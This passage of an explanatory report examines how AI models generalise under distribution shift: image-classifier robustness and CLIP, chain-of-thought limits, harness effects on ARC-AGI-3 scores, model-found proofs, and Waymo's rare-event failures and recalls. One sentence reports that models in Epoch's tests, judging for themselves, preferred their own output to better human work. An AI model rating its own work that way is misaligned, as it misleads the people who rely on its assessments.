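The longest record of this gap comes from image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by following the original ImageNet collection procedure as closely as they could. Existing networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. Their ranking stayed almost the same, however, and the better networks lost somewhat less accuracy.

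Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same regularity for many other shifts, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera traps. Let acc_P be a model's accuracy on the training distribution and acc_Q its accuracy on the shifted one. Across a wide range of models,

Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) ≈ b · Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + c,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve, and b and c depend on the shift but hardly on the model. Changing the design of the network, the length of training or the amount of data from P moved a model along the line, not above it.

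If b is 1 and c is −0.35, a model with 76 per cent accuracy on familiar pictures gets about 64 per cent on the new ones, and a model with 90 per cent gets about 82 per cent. The more accurate model is still better on the new pictures, and its accuracy falls by 8 points rather than 12. But the shift multiplies its errors by about 1.8, compared with about 1.5 for the other model. Improvement on the training distribution carries over to the new pictures but does not make the model less sensitive to the shift.

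To measure whether a model does better than the line predicts, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined its effective robustness as

acc_Q(f) − β(acc_P(f)),

where β(a) is the accuracy on Q that the line predicts for a model with accuracy a on P. They tested 204 ImageNet models, and most techniques that were supposed to make networks robust had an effective robustness of about zero on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but came nowhere near closing the gap.

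The line is only an observed pattern, and it fails in some of the cases that matter most for safety. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relationship for tissue slides from a new hospital, where a model's score at the familiar hospitals poorly predicts its score at the new one. This is consistent with the shortcuts and underspecified networks described earlier.

### Where CLIP's robustness came from

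CLIP, released in 2021, was far above the line. It learned from 400 million pairs of pictures and text from the web, and could classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared it with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet that had the same accuracy there.

| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
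|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New ImageNet test set | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects in odd positions | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

If ResNet-101 is close to the line, CLIP's effective robustness is about 6 points on the new test set and about 51 on the renditions. CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of those differences made it more robust.

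Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, examined five possible causes of CLIP's unusual robustness: the size of the training set, the variety of its pictures, the use of text during training, the use of text at test time, and the loss function. In one experiment, they recovered the original web captions for about 460,000 ImageNet pictures and trained CLIP on those pairs. This version was trained with text and CLIP's loss function but only on ImageNet's pictures, and it lost the unusual robustness. They concluded that the variety of the training pictures was the main cause and that the other four contributed little or nothing.

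Varied training data may help simply because it includes near-copies of the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by removing pictures from the web collection LAION until its closest matches to the test pictures were no closer than ImageNet's. A CLIP model trained on the rest did worse on some tests, but its overall performance remained high, so near-copies explain only part of the advantage.

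A year later, the same group filtered the training data more drastically. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues sorted LAION pictures by style and trained CLIP only on natural photographs, excluding drawings, paintings and sketches. CLIP lost much of its performance on renditions. The group describes the generalisation of web-trained models as largely an illusion.

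The two results are compatible. CLIP can recognise a sketch of a particular dog without having seen one in training, as long as it has seen other sketches. It can combine a familiar object with a familiar style, much as the video generators handled new combinations of familiar objects, but it does much worse when the style itself is missing from training. "Illusion" seems too strong, since combining familiar parts is a useful form of generalisation, though it is a different ability from coping with an unfamiliar style.

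The size of CLIP's lead depends on which images count as similar to its training data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, pointed out that ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model trained on LAION performs on its own training distribution. When they also accounted for accuracy on LAION-like images, the apparent gains shrank.

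The strongest evidence that the gap can close comes from LAION-C, where the best models matched people on deliberately artificial distortions. One of these distortions, a mosaic of small photographs, is in a sense a new style, so varied training can produce some robustness to styles it doesn't cover. But the test uses distortions that leave the object recognisable to people, and it does not show how far that robustness extends to new kinds of object or to shortcuts.

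In vision, training on ten million more daytime photographs raises accuracy on unfamiliar images only as much as the gain on familiar images predicts. Of the two approaches, only adding ten million photographs from new places, cameras and weather has a good record of raising accuracy beyond that prediction.

### Chains of thought on unfamiliar problems

Reasoning at run time might help where more varied training data alone does not, because an unfamiliar problem can often be broken into familiar steps. A particular sum of two 50-digit numbers may never appear in a model's training data, but every sum of two single digits does. If the model writes out its steps, called a chain of thought, each step can fall within the training distribution even when the whole problem does not.

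Errors accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. If each step is right with a probability of 99 per cent, a chain of 100 steps is right only 37 per cent of the time. If the model rereads each step and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the chance that a step is wrong falls to about one in 1,000, and the whole chain succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Long reasoning therefore depends as much on correcting mistakes as on getting individual steps right the first time.

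Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested how language models handle reasoning steps, or arrangements of steps, that were not in their training data. They trained models from scratch on letter-string puzzles. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the letters along the string. The training examples showed the steps as well as the answer. Because the researchers wrote all the examples, they knew exactly what was out of distribution.

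The models were essentially perfect within the training distribution, but got almost no puzzles right when these required a combination of operations not seen in training. They often wrote plausible steps but reached a wrong answer, or wrote steps that were correct for a similar puzzle from training. They also failed on strings of a different length, and tended to add or drop letters to restore the familiar length. Fine-tuning on very few examples of the new kind restored accuracy. The paper treats this as a patch rather than generalisation, because the next new kind would need its own examples. It calls chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

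The results may not apply to larger models because the models tested were tiny. The standard one had four layers, represented each token by 32 numbers, and had fewer than a million connection strengths in all, whereas a large current model has hundreds of billions or more. The researchers report that their findings held at other sizes. Narrow training is probably a more serious problem than size, since every model in the study learned only from letter puzzles. Training on two operations does little to teach a model the general idea of applying any operation after any other. More varied combinations in training greatly helped the video generators of Kang, Yue and colleagues, and might help here too.

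The study shows that writing out steps does not by itself produce generalisation, but it cannot show how a model behaves after training on mathematics, code and much of the web, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning.

A simpler test on larger models had mixed results. *At the Edge of Understanding* added typing errors to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The table shows the effect of misspelling 5 per cent of the words.

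| Model | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-thinking-nano, the only reasoning model of the three, lost the fewest points, and in most cases its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typo. But it also started with the fewest errors. On the scale that Miller and colleagues use, its accuracy fell by 0.26 and that of GPT-4o mini by 0.25. Assuming a slope of 1, the two are on the same line, so the reasoning model has no effective robustness relative to GPT-4o mini. Three models are too few to fit a line, and newer models have overtaken these small ones. Typos are also common on the web, so they are at most a mild shift from the training data. Still, one would have expected reasoning to help more with a mistake that the model can detect.

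### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games released in March 2026, tests whether a system can learn something new by acting, whereas an exam question can be answered only once, from what the model already knows. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of legal actions. The player isn't told what the objects are, how the rules work or what the goal is, and has to find out by trying.

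The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation behind the benchmark had about 500 members of the public play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system scores 100 per cent if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline, and loses points for levels that it fails or completes in more actions. This is a higher standard than it sounds because the baseline leaves out people who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

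Counting actions is a sensible way to test generalisation. A program that tries everything may eventually solve a game it does not understand, but it will use far too many moves. A system that finishes in fewer moves than most people must either have worked out the rules quickly or known something similar beforehand.

At first the leading models could hardly play the games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1 per cent. The best verified score on the semi-private games, which developers cannot inspect, was 0.51 per cent in March 2026. In July it was 7.78 per cent, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

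### What the model could remember

The two set-ups use the same network, with the same connection strengths, but different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers from one request to the next (TNW, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

OpenAI had investigated the effect of the harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. After every move, the standard harness deleted the private reasoning behind it. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not its plans, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much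 output as before.

ARC Prize's second harness preserves a model's reasoning in a similar way. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the foundation's December results, which include newer models' scores with both harnesses. The table combines these results with the September figures and with ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
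|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

(The running list gives one score per model without naming the harness. For Claude Fable 5.2 it must come from a more favourable one than the standard.)

The choice of harness even changes which model comes first. The standard figures are the right ones for comparing models over time, and TNW criticises news reports, including its own, that set Astra's 99.9 per cent against the earlier model's 7.8. The fair comparison is 62.7 against 7.8, which is still an eightfold rise in two months. The other column is more informative for judging whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. Human players remember their earlier reasoning, so a test that discards the model's reasoning measures note-taking as well as learning. ARC Prize defends the standard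 harness by arguing that a truly general system should cope with it.

More surprisingly, the continuity of the reasoning mattered more than the amount. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the harness that preserves its state, far above its best score in the standard harness. On games that both harnesses solved, the state-preserving one also used 49 per cent fewer tokens. Long hidden deliberation does not easily explain the high score at "none". More likely, the model can infer a good deal from each move and needs to keep what it has inferred.

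### Rules as programs

According to ARC Prize, Astra kept notes in a shorthand it developed for each game, recording the objects, their positions, the rules and unfinished plans. In one game with extendable parts, a note set out a sequence of changes: extend the part of colour 8 to length 3, retract the part of colour 10 to length 2, then shorten the first part to length 1. In another game, Astra recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything.

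In another set-up, PRO-LONG, the model could also write and run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols' movements. Another program compared predictions with what happened in the game. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such help.

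Zeng and colleagues built a harness, Schema, that makes this way of working compulsory. The model must decide which parts of the grid are objects, write the game's rules as a program, check that the program reproduces everything observed so far, and plan its moves inside the program. If a prediction fails, the model revises the rules. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, compared with 13.33 per cent in the standard harness. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached about 99 per cent. In both cases, Zeng and colleagues ran low-scoring games a second time and counted the better score. This will have raised the scores, but it is very unlikely to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of about 80 points.

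GPT-5.6 Sol's weights were the same throughout, so in July, when it appeared unable to play these games, it already had whatever it needed to master them. Failure in one harness is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, whether that ability is useful or dangerous.

Smaller open models can follow the same procedure. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on one graphics card without internet access. Each agent tests its hypotheses about a game with short series of moves, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The agents do not train on the test games. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices, including reinforcement learning for some of the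 submissions. Tufa Labs, which won the competition with 72.56 per cent, had taken a simpler approach in an earlier round. According to ARC Prize, the team kept its harness light, let the model write code, and credited its progress to better base models and the use of images instead of hand-built tools, which suggests that a harness cannot supply an ability the model lacks.

### Why acting changes the problem

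These results are consistent with the theorems about distribution shift, which concern a learner that must answer on a new distribution Q using labelled examples from P alone. A player of ARC-AGI-3 receives examples from Q with every move. The bound that was infinite at a weight ratio of ρ = 0 becomes finite because some of the examples now come from Q.

In the cats and dogs example, a single photo with a yellow pixel and a correct label would exclude the XOR rule. A learner that can choose its experiments can eliminate wrong rules even faster. If 1,000 rules fit everything it has seen, and each experiment eliminates half of those that remain, ten experiments are enough to find the right one. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average, so it must have chosen its experiments well or started with few plausible rules.

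Training helps a model start with few plausible rules. The games are new, but they draw on a small stock of ideas such as objects, counting, movement and obstacles. A model trained on descriptions of thousands of games, and on writing programs for many, has already encountered most of those ideas. This breadth of training may give these models the inductive bias that was missing in the networks discussed in earlier sections, which were trained on orbits or simulated balls. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar puzzle games the training included.

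The games are also easier to learn from than a hospital or a motorway. ARC Prize points out that they have fixed rules, closed-ended goals and no element of chance, and it does not regard the score as proof of general intelligence. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, so one clean experiment can conclusively refute a rule, and mistakes only use up moves.

### Proofs that were in no training set

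Mathematics provides stronger evidence that models can go beyond their training data, because a model cannot have memorised the solution to an open problem. OpenAI mentions in its account of the ARC-AGI-3 settings that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. This conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, states that if no single line in a network is the only link between two parts, there is a set of loops that together use every line exactly twice. The same model scored 7.8 per cent on the puzzle games in the standard harness, so its ability in mathematics was a poor guide to its score on the games.

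OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Faisal's list of the year's proofs includes one by OpenAI about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force, and one of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproved since 1859.

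A proof has one great advantage over most other work, which is that one can check it. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000. On its own it is nearly always wrong. With a reliable checker and 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one accepted proof is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent.

Search can therefore turn a very unreliable generator into a reliable system, and this must account for some of the success in mathematics.

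Search cannot account for all of a model's success at finding new proofs. If a proof took 100 steps with ten options at each, blind search would face 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, and no computer could examine more than a negligible share. The model therefore has to propose promising steps in an argument that nobody has written before. This is generalisation by any ordinary standard, even if each step resembles something in the training data.

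### Work that is hard to check

Much of what people want from AI has no such checker. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from the research group's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop after their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

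The tasks all come from one organisation, Epoch, and are judged by its own high standard. Its employees also know things about its readers and habits that the instructions may have left out. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the result is far from a general failure.

Research reports are a familiar kind of text, and the web contains many of them. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are probably further from anything in training, yet the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed those perfectly. Novelty alone therefore can't explain where current models succeed and fail. The games signal when a player has completed a level, but a model gets no comparable signal when it has picked out the right finding. When left to judge for themselves, the models in Hong's tests preferred their own output to better work by people.

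An unreliable checker limits what search can achieve. Suppose again that one attempt in 1,000 is right, but the checker also accepts 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts the 100 right answers and about 1,000 wrong ones, so only about 9 per cent of accepted answers are right. More attempts produce more accepted answers, but the share that are right stays the same. If the wrong answers that pass look convincing, a person may do little better than the checker at spotting them.

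### Two readings of the same results

On one reading, large models have learned to generalise broadly, and their remaining failures will gradually disappear as they improve. The proofs and the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 support this reading. On a more cautious reading, very broad training supplies the parts of a solution, search combines them, and feedback selects the combinations that work. This explains the same successes, as well as why the harness mattered so much and why the models did worse on Epoch's tasks.

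The cautious reading fits the evidence better, but it still allows for a significant advance. Forming a hypothesis, testing it and revising it is a general method that much of human science also uses. A system that can apply this method to a game it has never seen is free of the limits of a fixed classifier in an important respect. But it still needs information about the new situation. In the vision experiments, that information came from more varied training pictures, in the games from the consequences of moves, and in mathematics from the rules of proof.

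The two readings differ most where feedback is late, noisy or missing, and where a wrong action cannot be undone. ARC-AGI-3 tests none of these conditions. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new applications of known ones. Whether it helps decide between the readings will depend on the scoring. If a player can find out immediately whether an idea works, a high score would be compatible with both readings.

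## Rare events in automated driving

Driving gives a learner much less feedback than a puzzle game does. A car can cover millions of miles without a serious crash, and nobody can undo one. Engineers therefore have few real examples of serious crashes to use in training a car to avoid them or in testing whether it has learned to.

### How far a car must drive to prove itself

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how much driving the check would take. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles of driving. Write F for this rate per mile, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and imagine a driverless fleet that has not yet killed anyone. If it were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the fleet's rate is below F, we need enough miles to bring that chance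 down to 5 per cent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

This is the shortest possible test because it allows no deaths, but a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would still have a 78 per cent chance of failing it by having at least one death in 275 million miles. Allowing one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the fleet of 100.

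Less severe harm is much easier to measure. Crashes cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a company's cars would need to drive only about 4 million miles without an injury to show a lower rate. The company can therefore find out fairly early whether its cars injure fewer people, but only much later whether they kill fewer. The injury record is a useful guide to deaths only if the same kinds of mistake cause both.

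Alphabet's driverless-taxi company Waymo has grown from 55 cars in 2016, when it was a Google project, to about 4,500 now. Driving round the clock at 25 miles per hour, that many cars would cover 275 million miles in about 100 days. But this would be a test on the public, with passengers on board, so the company could not complete it before offering rides.

The formula also assumes that the driver and the roads stay the same. A software update can introduce a new fault, so miles from the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. Miles on city streets are similarly weak evidence about safety on freeways.

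### The curse of rarity

The title of *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) refers to the problem that safety-critical events are rare and can vary in very many ways. Nearly all driving data come from driving in which nothing goes wrong, so they contain almost no information about crashes. A network trained on these data gets a very noisy estimate of how to change its weights to avoid a crash.

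A simplified calculation gives an idea of the noise. Let a fraction p of scenes be critical, let each critical scene contribute g to the gradient for some weight, and let the other scenes contribute nothing. The true average is then pg. If a batch contains n scenes, the standard deviation of its estimate, divided by the true average, is

√((1 − p) / (np)), or about 1/√(np) when p is small.

If one scene in a million is critical and a batch contains 1,000 scenes, about 999 batches in 1,000 contain no critical scene and give an estimate of zero. The remaining batch gives an estimate about 1,000 times too large. Reducing the error to 10 per cent would take 100 million scenes. Ordinary scenes also affect the weights, for instance by teaching the car to stay in its lane, which adds more noise.

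The variety of rare events makes the problem worse. A closed lane may have cones, barrels or a parked truck with a flashing arrow, and it may be dry or wet, empty or full of workers. A network trained on one of these scenes may not have learned to handle another.

One remedy that Liu and Feng propose is to concentrate training on the critical events. If engineers raise the share of critical scenes from p to q, they can multiply each one's contribution by p/q, so that the average is still pg. The relative error becomes

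√((1 − q) / (nq)).

With q at one half, 100 scenes give the same 10 per cent error that previously required 100 million. But someone has to find or create the critical scenes, recognise them as critical, and know roughly how often they occur. Weighting cannot account for kinds of events that are absent from the collection, so this method does not reduce the missing mass.

Engineers may not want to correct for frequency, however. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch (2024) point out that safety engineers measure risk as exposure times severity, whereas standard training counts every example equally. A scrape that happens once in 10,000 miles carries the same risk as an accident that is 1,000 times worse and happens once in 10 million miles. The researchers describe how training can account for severity, either by giving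 severe cases more weight in the loss or by including more of them in the data. Both methods deliberately make training unlike real driving. Taken too far, they could produce a car that brakes for shadows and endangers the traffic behind it.

### What simulation can and cannot supply

Simulation is an obvious source of critical scenes. Engineers can stage the same near miss thousands of times with nobody at risk, change the other car's speed slightly each time, and repeat the whole series after every software update. They can also use the results to estimate a death rate that would take too long to measure on the road:

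deaths per mile = Σ rᵢ · cᵢ.

Here rᵢ is how often event i occurs per mile of real driving, and cᵢ is the chance that the car's response leads to a death. For example, a lorry might shed its load in front of a car once in 100,000 miles, and the car's response might cause a death once in 1,000 such events. This event alone would cause one death per 100 million miles, which is nearly the total rate for human drivers. We would expect only two or three of these deaths in 275 million miles of real driving, but about ten in 10,000 simulated runs of the event, which is enough for a rough estimate of cᵢ.

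The estimate of c is only as accurate as the simulation of tyres, cameras and other drivers. The frequency r has to be measured on real roads. The sum leaves out any event that nobody thought to simulate, which in effect assumes that such events cause no deaths.

Abrecht and colleagues explain why no list of events will be complete. Engineers can describe a car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work, only in broad terms such as weather, road type and traffic. At the level of pixels, the number of possible scenes is practically infinite. The researchers therefore recommend recording real drives in many conditions, which also captures details that nobody specified. Synthetic data may represent parts of the domain in the wrong proportions or leave them out. The domain also changes. When electric scooters first appeared, many collections of training images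 contained none, so a detector trained on them would generally have mistaken scooter riders for pedestrians. A simulator from the same period would have had the same gap.

Simulators that learn from video do not need a list of events, but the video generators that Peddi and colleagues tested tended to turn accidents into routine scenes.

### Waymo's 2026

Waymo carries passengers without a driver in 15 American metropolitan areas. When it finds a safety defect, it must report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and these reports are the best public record of how rare events have affected a large fleet. Waymo's recalls are usually software updates, since it owns the cars and can change them remotely.

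In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus but then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

In May, Waymo issued a recall over flooding after an incident in San Antonio on 20 April, described in Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, on faster roads, a car might slow down without stopping when it detected a potentially impassable flooded lane.

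NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's chronology of the freeway problems, which started in Phoenix. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active roadworks. The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could identify and address the causes.

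On 8 June Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,871 cars. The company began updating them on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car down if it might be inside one. None of the 13 entries had led to a collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

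The entries resumed, with eight between 1 October and 6 November, according to the next recall filing, reported by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November Waymo changed its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones, according to the same filing, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

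California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates this to 5 November. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits the 9 November entry in the federal filing. If that entry describes the same three cars, they drove into the closure after the software change meant to prevent such entries.

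In the DMV's other example, police were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, using their cars to slow all the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states as well.

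On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned hand signals at intersections. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

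News reports give the number of recalled cars as either 3,871 or 4,488 because they refer to different recalls. The June filing covers 3,871 cars that had Waymo's fifth-generation system and could drive on freeways without a driver. The November recalls cover 4,488 cars. Rivers reports that these include both the fifth and sixth generations and are apparently the whole fleet.

### Missing data or bad decisions

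It would be natural to blame these failures on gaps in the training data, but Waymo's filings support this only in part.

| Recall | What the cars did | What the filing indicates |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Stopped, then drove on too early | The cars had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles |
| Floods, May 2026 | Slowed down but did not always stop | The car had detected the flooded lane |
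| Roadworks, June 2026 | Drove past closure signs or between cones | The cars gave other hazards too much priority, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both |

In the flood case, the car detected the danger but responded inadequately. A better detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have helped much, since the car already had a reason to stop. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as an interim remedy. These changes kept cars away from floods but did not improve how the cars would respond to one.

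The school-bus fault looks like a side effect of features meant to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of priority vehicles. The filing links the fault to those features, and Waymo traced it to a particular software release. But this explanation may be incomplete. In November NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

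Waymo gave two explanations for its cars entering roadworks, joined by "and/or". The filing does not identify which explanation applies to which car, and the cause field on the official form is blank. The Phoenix entries may have involved missing map information, because the closures were planned in advance and Waymo's first response was to improve awareness of them. In the Bay Area, a car that drove between cones to avoid another hazard may have recognised the cones and still made the wrong choice.

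Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, asks whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning is partly responsible, but gives no evidence that it is. An end-to-end system learns the whole task, from sensor data to driving decisions, without separate planning rules written by engineers. If the switch were partly responsible, the distinction between missing data and bad planning would partly disappear, because the car would learn its priorities from examples too. Those examples would contain many cars steering round an obstacle and few that had to stay behind one because the next lane was closed.

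The filings do not establish that missing training data caused any of the failures. The training data probably included cones, since roadworks are common. If data were the problem, the rarity probably lay in a combination, such as a lane closure together with another hazard. Such cases would be in the long tail rather than strictly out of distribution.

A recognition error does not always cause harm. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that has never seen a certain stop sign and may mistake it for another sign that also requires stopping, in which case the car still stops as it should. In the flood recall, by contrast, the car recognized the flooding correctly but took the wrong action.

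### The crash record

Potter reports that Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers. A company's claims about its own safety deserve some suspicion, but Waymo has published the method behind earlier versions of these figures.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driving without a person at the wheel up to January 2025. The researchers, from Waymo, compared the cars' crashes per mile with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities. They found that the cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. This is strong evidence that the cars were safer than average human drivers on the streets where they operated.

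The evidence is weaker for deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would be little evidence of a lower death rate. The study also ended before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, and its comparison covered streets other than freeways, so it can't show how well the cars handle closed freeway lanes.

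The choice of human benchmark matters too. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but an estimated 382 once unreported ones are included. Comparing every bump in a driverless car with only the reported crashes of people would be unfair to the car. On the other hand, the average human driver is a low standard for some purposes. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was involved in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. Leaving those crashes out, and making no adjustment for miles, lowers the human rate to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles and raises the failure-free distance from 275 to about 466 million. (This is a rough figure, since alcohol did not necessarily cause all of those crashes.)

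The cars can have a good crash record despite the recalls, because none of the 13 entries in the spring or the 11 in the autumn led to a collision. But such entries could still be substantially dangerous. If they were independent, the chance of a collision per entry could be as high as 12 per cent and there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 24. The true uncertainty is larger because several cars entered the same roadworks, so the entries were not all independent.

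Koopman mainly criticizes how Waymo handles problems once it knows about them. With the school buses, the floods and the roadworks, Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and then had more incidents. Koopman also notes that each recall followed prominent news coverage, but concedes that this does not prove the coverage caused it. The June filing supports the first criticism, since seven cars entered roadworks in May, after the April measures. The autumn entries, which came after Koopman wrote, also support it.

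The 11 entries don't prove that the June update was useless. The public filings don't include how many freeway miles the cars drove or how many closures they passed, so the rate of entries can't be calculated from them. If Waymo's freeway driving had grown tenfold, 11 entries could even be an improvement. NHTSA and the DMV can reasonably object to recurring entries whatever the rate.

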